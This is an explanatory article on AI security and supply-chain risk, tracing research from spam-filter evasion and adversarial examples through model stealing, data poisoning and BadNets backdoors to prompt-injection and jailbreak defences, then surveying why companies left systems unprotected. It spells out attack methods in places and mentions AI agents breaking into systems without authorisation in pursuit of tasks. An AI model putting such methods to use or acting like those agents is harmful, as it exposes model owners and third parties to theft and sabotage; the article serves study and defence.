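# Security of AI systems and their supply chains: how the risk was overlooked, recognised and addressed

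## What the AI ecosystem consists of and how it can be attacked

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. Hardly any organisation builds such a system alone. A typical one uses text from the web, a model trained by another company, software written by volunteers it has never met and computing time from a cloud provider. These outside inputs make up the system's AI supply chain, and an attacker who gets into one part of the chain can often reach the systems that depend on it.

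Sources differ on what the AI supply chain includes. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) divides it into four parts: libraries, datasets, models and applications. Brackett's *Supply chain* (2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, also includes raw materials and manufacturing capacity, because the risks it covers include disruption and dependence on other countries. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and seven agencies from other countries, uses categories better suited to studying attacks: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

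### One chatbot, from its data to its tools

Suppose a broadband company wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about bills and faults. In this invented example, the parts the company needs are real.

Long before the company gets involved, a model developer has collected text from the web, trusting everyone who can edit a page that its software copies. The company adds several years of its own support conversations, so it trusts its customers, who wrote half of that text, and the contractor who marked which replies were good. Any of these people could attempt data poisoning, which means planting or altering training data to change what a model learns. The usual integrity check is a checksum, a short value computed from a file that changes if somebody alters the file on its way to the user. But NCSC-NZ points out that a checksum compares the data only with the source's own copy, so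 data poisoned before publication will pass.

Training turns the data into model weights, numbers that are enough to run the model when combined with its code. The company then trains the model a little further on its own conversations, using rented machines. It now trusts the developer's staff, the cloud provider and whoever wrote the training code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists that code, including its random number generator, among the things an attacker might control. An attacker at this stage can install a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The company's tests will not find it unless one happens to contain the trigger.

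The company got its model from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. The developer had saved the model to a file (serialization) and uploaded it. The company trusts whoever holds the uploading account and whatever scanning the hub does. Some kinds of model file can run code on the machine that loads them. The download may also include smaller pieces that a reviewer can easily miss, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two. A malicious adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, changes the model's behaviour without altering the main weights. Someone who tampers with the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes, can change how dangerous strings are split.

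To run the model, the company's engineers install software from a package registry, a public store of components such as PyPI for the Python language. Each package pulls in others, so the engineers end up trusting maintainers they don't know. They also have to trust the firm that hosts the release pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish the chatbot, and the author of every script the pipeline calls. The pipeline is a good place to attack because it tends to hold the credentials for publishing, and a change made there goes out to customers as an ordinary update.

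The finished chatbot runs in the cloud on an inference server, a program that keeps the model loaded and returns its answers. A gateway in front of it routes requests and stores API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to each other and that the provider uses to bill the right customer. The company trusts the provider and, to some extent, the other customers on the same hardware. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists ordinary failures for this layer. Somebody may leave a server without a password, which lets a stranger use up expensive GPU time or copy the model, or put a configuration file where anyone on the web can read the keys in it.

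Finally, the company gives the chatbot tools by connecting it to the customer database and the payment system, so that it can look up an account, test a line and issue a refund. The company is then trusting anyone whose words reach the model, including the customer typing into the chat box. Prompt injection is text placed in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares supply-chain attacks on chatbots with those on ordinary websites. It finds that both have the same structure, an untrusted component from outside, but that the risk is larger for chatbots because they have access to the logged-in customer's data and conversation history.

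Attackers target some parts of the ecosystem more than others. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee, who runs the security company Zentera Systems, says most active incidents occur in developers' everyday workflows and in open-source package repositories. In his experience, manipulated weights and compromised tool connectors still appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. This is one vendor's impression, and he gives no counts. NCSC-NZ and its partners are more worried about data. They cite joint reporting that adversaries already poison training sets, but they name no case.

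The broadband company cannot vet all these parties, but it can limit what each could do if it turned hostile or an attacker took over its account. This principle, called least privilege, means giving each person, program or key only the access its task requires. The chatbot's database account can open only the record of the customer who is logged in. The refund tool can issue refunds only up to a set amount, and a human approves anything larger. The inference server can load the model but cannot overwrite the stored copy. With these limits, the company might lose a refund to a successful prompt injection, when it could otherwise have lost the whole customer database. Lee similarly argues for separating developers' machines from the rest of the network. He thinks this reduces risk more per dollar than monitoring AI tools does, because the barrier holds whichever exploit the attacker used.

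Least privilege is a limited defence, particularly for AI, because a backdoored model with minimal permissions still gives bad advice to everyone who supplies the trigger. Each permission the company withholds also limits what the chatbot can do for customers, so there will always be pressure to grant more.

### The hardware underneath

The evidence for attacks on hardware comes mostly from laboratory demonstrations. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) used Rowhammer, in which a program accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and flips bits there. It produced only eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, but a single one could cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in the table that determines which memory each program may touch. This let an ordinary user's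 program read other programs' GPU memory, including language-model weights, and take over the host computer. Both attacks require that the attacker can already run code on the card and that its error correction is off, and the team knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. Firmware, the software built into devices, can also be attacked. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report from 2026, the security firm Eclypsium used the small processors that help to run and manage servers to change a model's weights in memory, after which the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attacker needs network access to those processors, and certain protections have to be off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios; two outside experts found the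 work credible. Tampering with the chip itself has also worked in the laboratory. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between a few of the model's neurons and two small circuits on the chip, so that scans of the model alone found nothing. Getting such a chip into a data centre, as a counterfeit or through a bribed supplier, has only been proposed. The counterfeits found so far appear to be ordinary fraud. Chinese authorities once seized over 40,000 relabelled Nvidia GPUs, but Tom's Hardware describes such scams as aimed at uninformed consumers, and ERAI's *2025 Annual Report* on counterfeit parts suggests that high-end AI components are harder to fake.

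### What an attack can damage

Security engineers classify the damage from an attack by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its data without permission, and that the system does what its owner built it to do. Availability means the people who rely on the system can use it when they need it.

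An attacker could breach confidentiality by questioning the broadband chatbot until it reproduces a support conversation from its training data, with another customer's address in it. Model extraction, copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it and recording the answers, also breaches confidentiality. NIST classes both as "privacy" attacks. The classic attack on integrity is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues describe stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed-limit signs after such alterations. An attacker can reduce availability by sending queries designed to make the model compute for as long as possible, so that real customers have to wait. One break-in can damage all three, since an intruder on an open inference server may copy the model, alter it and use up its computing time.

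Misuse is a different problem from an attack on an AI system. If a fraudster pays for a subscription and has a chatbot write convincing scam e-mails, the chatbot still works, and the harm falls on other people. NIST includes misuse in its taxonomy for generative AI, and Vassilev defines it as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that the owner has put on a system's use. But preventing misuse is largely about limiting what a model will do for its users, whereas security is about who can get at the model and change it. The two problems overlap when an attacker gains a capability by breaking in. For example, a criminal with a stolen API key can run the same scam at someone else's expense, and a thief who has stolen a model's weights can run the model and remove its restrictions.

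### Who attacks, and what they want

Criminals can make money from an AI system's computing time, its customer data, and keys they can use or resell. NCSC-NZ reports, for example, that in 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library so that people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware.

States attack AI systems to steal secrets and sometimes to sabotage them. A foreign intelligence service might want to steal an advanced model's weights or what officials type into it, or to change its answers without anyone noticing. In another demonstration, according to Scripps News, Eclypsium's researchers greatly raised the probability that a model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. There is no obvious way to make money from such a change, but an intelligence service could use it.

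Competitors want the model, or the knowledge of how to train one, without paying for the research. Insiders already have the access that other attackers must steal, and may be working for any of them. The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how these categories can overlap. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, US prosecutors charged him with taking more than 1,000 confidential files on Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into supercomputers, while he secretly worked for two technology companies in China. They also allege that he promised to help the country catch up in computing power when he applied to a Shanghai talent programme. Ding pleaded not guilty, most recently in September 2025.

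The newest kind of attacker is the AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an e-mail account. Agents have broken into systems that nobody had authorised them to enter, most prominently at Hugging Face in July 2026. It is unclear how far an agent can be said to want anything. The nearest thing it has to a motive is the task its operator set, and it may attack a third party because the break-in looks like a step towards finishing that task. Deterrents that work on a thief, such as the fear of prison, do not work on an agent, though they may still work on the company that runs it.

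### Three assumptions to test

A common claim is that people at first assumed the AI ecosystem was secure. This is too vague to check because it is unclear who assumed it and about which part. It can be tested if it is split into three assumptions: that data and inputs are trustworthy, that published components are safe to use, and that AI developers are not targets.

A successful attack is weak evidence for any of them, because it shows only that a defence was missing, and people leave defences out for reasons other than trust. For instance, two cloud providers rented out GPUs of a kind vulnerable to Rowhammer with error correction off by default. Lin and colleagues report that turning it on slows the cards by up to 10% and uses 6% of their memory. Nobody had demonstrated the attack on these cards until 2025. A provider who left the setting alone may never have thought about security, or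 may have weighed the known slowdown and memory loss against an attack that nobody had yet demonstrated. What people designed, checked and paid for before the attacks is better evidence.

The way researchers built and tested their systems shows whether they assumed that nobody would manipulate the data and inputs. If the standard methods treated every training example as a fair sample of the world, and the standard tests included no attacker, researchers were making that assumption in practice, whatever they privately believed. The assumption was never universal, since spam filters have faced attackers from the start.

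The safety of published components depended on whether engineers verified what they downloaded and whether hubs and software libraries made the safe option the default. The topics researchers chose give a hint about these habits. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) cites a count by Hu and colleagues of 59 articles, of which 19 concentrated on the model itself and 24 looked only at ChatGPT, leaving the wider supply chain aside. The count covers only academic research, though, and engineers may have been more or less careful than it suggests.

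Whether developers saw themselves as targets should be evident from who could copy the weights, how closely staff were monitored, and whether security plans covered attacks by foreign states. The Ding indictment dates his uploads to between May 2022 and May 2023, and Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, seven months after that period ended. The delay reflects poorly on Google's monitoring, but it is weaker evidence of whether Google saw itself as a target, because a company can expect theft and still fail to catch an employee with authorised access.

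## 2004 to 2017: machine learning built without an attacker in mind

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of examples and then use it on others. They can expect it to work only if the new examples resemble the old ones. Researchers turned this expectation into a formal assumption, that training data and later inputs come from the same probability distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, call the assumption stationarity. Training picks, from some family of functions, the function f* with the smallest total error on the training examples:

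f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its correct label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula contains only past examples, and stationarity is the reason to expect that a function with a low loss on them will also do well on future ones.

An attacker removes that reason. A filter that misjudges one message in a thousand looks excellent in a test, but a spammer who finds that one message can send a million copies of it. The inputs now depend on the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for data that drifts over time don't solve this, because they don't allow for data that changes in response to the classifier. An attacker who can reach the training set can also break the assumption by changing the examples the model learns from.

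Standard machine learning methods treated data and inputs as trustworthy. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues wrote that essentially all data-mining algorithms assumed the data to be independent of what the data miner did. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) still described learning algorithms as often assuming well-behaved training data. However, assuming stationarity, meaning that the data's distribution does not change, also makes the mathematics tractable, so even someone who expected attacks had a reason to assume it.

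### Spam filters and the people trying to beat them

The usual spam filter of the time, naive Bayes, scored each word by how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail. It added up the scores and blocked the message if the total passed a threshold. A spammer could therefore leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words common in legitimate mail until the total fell below the threshold.

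Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game between a spammer and a filter. Their test collection held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, of which an ordinary filter missed 94. When their simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. They then built a filter that calculated how likely each message was to be disguised spam, and it missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. However, the researchers knew exactly how the spammer would behave, and they assumed that nobody had tampered with the training data. When they let both sides keep adapting, the game never reached a stable outcome. The words the spammer added most became common in spam, so the filter began to treat them as suspicious. The spammer then stopped using them, and after a while they were safe to use again.

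The simulated spammer also knew every parameter of the filter, which a real one would not. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) gave their spammer only a test account and the ability to see which messages arrived. The spammer starts with a message that gets through and changes it word by word towards a blocked one until the filter blocks it. This produces two messages that differ by one word, one delivered and one blocked. Adding another word to one of them shows whether that word makes a message more or less likely to be blocked. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, this method usually found a way to disguise spam with at most 17% more word changes than the minimum needed. The median number of test messages ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and a mail provider might well notice that many.

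In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek found that a spammer who could send test queries needed to add only 30 words to get half of the blocked spam through. Without feedback, the spammer needed up to 150 words, chosen because they were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Random dictionary words backfired, since earlier spammers had used so many of them that the filters treated them as a sign of spam. The more accurate of the two filters tested was also easier to probe. It let through 31% less ordinary spam than the other, naive Bayes, but it relied on a few words with very large scores, so a spammer who found those words needed fewer changes.

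Practitioners disagreed about how much Bayesian poisoning mattered. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reported a finding that adding random or common words to spam did little against naive Bayes filters, but also a test in which poisoning made a filter more likely to block legitimate mail.

Barreno and colleagues extended the question from spam to learning systems in general. They classified attacks by whether they alter the training or only probe the finished model, whether they have a particular target, and what kind of failure they cause. Their running example was a program that watches a network for intrusions. An attacker might teach it to ignore one specific break-in, or cause so many false alarms that the administrator switches it off, after which any break-in would go unnoticed. They proposed defences, which they called speculative, including penalising complicated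 models, adding some randomness to the decision boundary and checking each retrained model against a set of known intrusions. They also noted that frequent retraining, the remedy Lowd and Meek had found promising, involves an unavoidable trade-off, because a system that learns more from incoming data also gives an attacker more influence over what it learns.

### Images that fool neural networks

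Spam filters had obvious enemies. Image classifiers did not, and the deep neural networks that took over image recognition after 2012 seemed to see much as people do. Researchers assumed that a change too small for a person to notice would not alter a network's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that it could. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network answer l:

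minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its valid range

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) found that, for every image and network tested, a barely visible change could make the network misclassify the image. It called these altered images adversarial examples. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every image an ostrich. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still left a network 51% accurate, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

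An image made to fool one network sometimes fooled others too, even networks trained on different examples. The share of altered digits that fooled a second network ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. Such transfer matters for security because an attacker can practise on their own model and then try the results on somebody else's. Szegedy and colleagues, however, presented their discovery as a puzzle about how networks generalise, and their first practical suggestion was to use the altered images as extra training data.

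Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper way to make them:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss of a network with weights θ on the image x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, up or down, and ε sets how much every pixel changes. The earlier search required solving an optimisation problem for each image, whereas this method needs one gradient, which the software for training networks already computes.

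The method works because many small changes can add up. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and its weights have a mean absolute value of 0.5. The attacker moves each input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The score rises by

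0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5

If a score above zero means "yes", an example that scored −2, a fairly clear "no", now scores 3 and becomes a "yes". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.16 if every weight is plus or minus 0.5. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of input values, which is large for an image because it has so many pixels.

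Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the problem arises because neural networks are too close to linear, since designers build them that way to make training easier. People had previously blamed the networks' nonlinearity. The success of such a crude method supports the newer view. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, one kind of network got 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change a large network's answer.

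These attacks required the network's weights or a good enough substitute, and the experiments altered image files directly. An attacker outside the laboratory may control only what is in front of the camera.

### Copying a model through its answers

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, were selling machine learning as a service. A customer could upload data, have a model trained on it and send the model queries. On Google and BigML, the customer could also charge other people to query the model. This business depends on people not being able to copy the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that people could copy models on these services by using the answers to their queries.

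The simplest case is logistic regression, a popular model that returns a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of inputs, called features, w is a list of weights, one per feature, and b is a constant. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chooses x and the service returns p, so each query gives a linear equation in which only w and b are unknown. A model with 10 features has 10 weights and one constant, so 11 independent queries recover the whole model if the service returns exact probabilities. The number of queries does not depend on how much data or computing time went into training. The attacker could first set every feature to 0, which reveals b, and then set one feature at a time to 1. If the first reply is 0.5, b is 0. If setting the first feature to 1 then raises the reply to 0.88, that feature's weight is about 2.

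On their test models of this type, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113. At Google's minimum price, that would have cost less than ten cents. They copied a larger model on Amazon's live service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, for ethical reasons or convenience. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, have no equations to solve, so the attackers mapped them by varying one feature at a time. The confidence value in each reply helped them identify which branch an input had reached.

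A copied model can also reveal its training data. One earlier attack reconstructed recognisable faces by repeatedly querying a face-recognition model, and would have needed about 800,000 queries to recover the faces of all 40 people in the training set. Copying the model first and running the attack on the copy took 41,216 queries.

The obvious defence was to return only the answer, without the probability. Tramèr and colleagues tested this and could still make copies that matched the original on over 99% of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries may deter some thieves, but customers lose the probabilities they were paying for. The exact solution above doesn't work on today's huge language models, though companies do copy the behaviour of commercial ones by querying them.

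### Corrupting what a model learns

An attacker who can add to the training data can create mistakes in a model instead of searching for existing ones. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated this on the support vector machine, a widely used classifier that draws the boundary between two classes with the widest possible gap on either side. The boundary depends mainly on the few examples closest to it, so a single example in the right place can move it a long way.

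The attack that Biggio and colleagues described in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* adds one example with a wrong label to the training data. It calculates how a small change to that example would move the trained classifier's boundary, changes the example in the direction that most increases the error on other data, and repeats. On handwritten digits, one such example raised the error to between 15% and 20%, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The attacker knew the learning algorithm and all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues conceded was generally unrealistic. They argued that a real attacker could gather similar data instead, and that their result described the worst case.

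Few outsiders could reach a training set that a company had assembled once and kept private. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) identifies systems that keep retraining on data collected during use as more exposed. Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016, appeared to be one such system. It was supposed to learn from its conversations, and within a day users had it posting racist and abusive messages, so Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, wrote that a group of users had mounted a coordinated attack on a weakness the company had missed, although it had prepared for many other kinds of abuse.

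Tay may not have been a case of data poisoning, though people often cite it as the first famous one. Some of its worst messages came from users who told it to repeat what they wrote, which involves no learning, and Microsoft never published a full technical account. Lee said Microsoft had tested for abuse, but it had apparently not planned for a crowd working together to find a gap in those tests.

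### BadNets and the model supply chain

Biggio's attacker could only add examples to somebody else's training data. As networks grew, training them took weeks on expensive processors. Demand was so high that the price of one Amazon machine with 16 GPUs reached $144 an hour two days before the deadline of a major machine-learning conference in 2017. Many users stopped training networks themselves. Some paid a cloud service to do it. Others downloaded a trained network and retrained part of it for their own task, which is called transfer learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what the supplier of such a network could do to its users.

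They assumed that the user would specify the network's design, keep some test data private and reject any network that scored too low on it. A malicious supplier has to pass this test and cannot add components to the design, so the backdoor must be in the weights. To insert it, the supplier copies some of the training images, adds a small trigger to each copy, relabels the copies and trains the network on the enlarged set. The network learns both the real task and the response to the trigger.

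Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in one corner as the trigger. They built 90 networks, one for each way of misreading one digit as another. On clean images, error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the trigger, the networks failed to give the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

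For a more realistic test, they used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. The triggers were images of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user might have noticed by checking each type of sign separately.

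The last experiment tested whether a backdoor would survive transfer learning. A user downloads the American network and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The earlier layers, which pick out shapes and colours, stay unchanged. Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons in those layers that responded only to the trigger, so they also made a version with the strength of the connections into these neurons multiplied by 20. The accuracy of the resulting Swedish classifiers was as follows:

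| American network the user started from | Clean Swedish signs | Swedish signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. It made the Swedish classifier less accurate on signs with the trigger, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer it gave. Strengthening the backdoor also reduced accuracy on clean signs somewhat. A user with nothing to compare against would have had little reason to suspect either version, and the version before strengthening was more accurate on clean signs than the network without a backdoor.

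Gu and colleagues then looked at how people obtained pre-trained networks, particularly from the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection at the time. They called the process of finding, downloading and retraining a network the "model supply chain", by analogy with physical goods, and concluded that users often got their models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored one. This is early evidence about the second assumption, that published components are safe to use. Because the evidence concerns what people did when they downloaded a model, the assumption is harder to explain away as a mathematical convenience. Still, nobody had found a malicious network in circulation, and a user in 2017 could reasonably have thought the risk remote.

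A backdoor is also harder to eliminate than an adversarial example. An adversarial example exploits a mistake that an honest developer would want to fix, whereas a backdoor uses the network's normal ability to recognise a pattern and respond to it. Even a complete fix for adversarial examples might therefore not remove a backdoor.

### Why the early defences failed

Researchers published many defences in these years, especially against adversarial examples, but most did not last. A defender usually has to move first, so the attacker can study the defence and design an attack for it. Researchers often tested new defences only against existing attacks. In effect, they repeated the field's original mistake by assuming that future attacks would come from the same distribution as past ones.

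The best early defence was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered images hardly helped. But the 17.9% was measured on images made with their own one-step formula, and when the network was still fooled, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%. Networks trained only against the one-step attack often do badly against an attacker who takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks against this many-step attack, and their approach has held up better than most other defences.

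Other defences hid the gradient without correcting the network's mistakes. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of a few values before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula for x' gives the attacker no direction to follow. The defence looks excellent in tests, but the attacker can compute the gradient as though the rounding were not there and then check the result against the complete system. The attacker can also make adversarial examples for an undefended network and rely on transfer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven depended on hiding the gradient. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part.

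The problem persisted after researchers had recognised it. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences whose designers had tried to account for attackers who adapt to the defence. They chose the thirteen as instructive cases, so their result does not measure the failure rate across the whole field. But it suggests that people are poor at attacking their own work, perhaps because designers have normally already blocked the attacks they thought of.

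NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification among the few defences that have proved resilient. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which is provably stable against changes below a certain size. Formal verification tries to prove that no change within set limits can alter the network's answer. These two methods offer mathematical guarantees, but only against the kind of change that the defender specified in advance. All three defences require more computing time or reduce accuracy. Even on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly, the best result reported by 2024 was about 74% correct under a strong attack with small pixel changes.

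Language models are harder to defend than image models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Part of the difficulty is that an attacker can change entire sentences, and nobody has defined a "small" change to a sentence in a way that would let a defender prove guarantees comparable to those for images.

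## 2018 to 2023: why companies left their AI systems unprotected

By 2018 researchers had published ways to fool, copy and corrupt machine-learning models, and companies were building such models into their products. In February 2019 the market research firm Gartner told companies to prepare for corrupted data, stolen models and adversarial examples (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*). Over the next few years, several teams of researchers asked people who built models professionally what they had done about these attacks. Most had done nothing specific to machine learning, though many used the passwords, encryption and access controls that protect other software.

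Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a model developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees and ten were cybersecurity companies, so the group should have been better prepared than most. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only three of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they secured those systems. (The paper's introduction says 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, apparently counting the three that gave no clear answer.) Six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

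The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning, six chose model theft, and four chose backdoored models, which can also come from a supplier. Nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on the software a system depends on. This suggests that the supply chain was not the first thing people thought of when they considered attacks on AI, although some may still have worried about suppliers, since each organisation could name only one attack.

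### What practitioners knew

Ignorance is the simplest explanation for the lack of defences. Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on learning systems. In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) tested individuals' knowledge with an online questionnaire in 2020. Of the 83 practitioners, 24% had never heard of any of the four kinds of attack it described, which included poisoning and adversarial examples. The share among practitioners in general was probably higher, because people who already cared about security and privacy were more likely to take part. Participants were unpaid and had been told the subject, and only 94 of the 1,471 people who opened the questionnaire finished it.

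In the same survey, 65% called securing their models important or very important, but there was almost no correlation between how important people thought security was and how much they knew about it (r = 0.07). Knowledge rose with years of experience (r = 0.36) and did not depend on level of education. Only 30% had learned anything about security at university.

Knowing more about AI security did not clearly lead to safer systems either. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data. It found no significant link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had. This only partly tests whether knowledge improves security, because a company that sells predictions has to let customers query its model, however much its engineers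 know.

People who had heard of the attacks often misunderstood them. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments. The participants drew their systems and marked where an attacker might strike, and many mixed up attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. When the interviewers asked about backdoors, by which they meant ones hidden in a network's weights, one participant answered that the only way in would be through malicious Python modules.

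This answer, which Bieringer and colleagues treated as a confusion of two fields, was a good guess about how attackers would get into AI systems, since attackers compromised a published AI library in 2024. The interviewers noticed that practitioners tended to think about whole systems, while researchers usually studied a single model on its own, so some of what looked like ignorance may have been a broader view of the risks.

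Other misunderstandings left systems exposed. Anyone who can send queries to a model can try to make adversarial examples for it. A participant in a later study let customers query models over the internet but believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to make such examples.

### Three barriers inside companies

That participant was one of 21 data scientists and engineers whom Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* to find out why companies did not use the defences that researchers had published. Nearly half had not known about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Mink and colleagues recruited them through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and paid them $89 each. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting only people interested in it. The interviews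 can show that an obstacle exists, but the team did not try to measure how common each one was, and freelancers may not be typical of the profession.

Mink and colleagues grouped what they heard into three barriers. The first was that practitioners had no institutional reason to learn about attacks. Their field produces more new work than anyone can read, so they learned what a project, a degree or a compliance course required. The compliance courses covered passwords and phishing. Clients, who set many of the project requirements, did not ask for protection against attacks on models. The exception was a defence contractor who regularly encountered such attacks, and even there the team usually had to add the requirement itself. Practitioners who did want to learn could read research papers, which many found hard to follow, or listen to podcasts, which described attacks but rarely remedies.

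Practitioners were also unable to assess the risk. They tested their models thoroughly, but for accuracy on ordinary data, which reveals little about how a model behaves when someone is trying to fool it. One participant promised colleagues a treat if they could break a model by typing in whatever they liked. Such informal testing can find odd failures, but it is a poor substitute for a systematic search. Only one of the 21 tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored released models for attacks. Some watched for falling accuracy or changes in the data, which might reveal large-scale poisoning but would probably miss a single fraudulent image that fooled the model.

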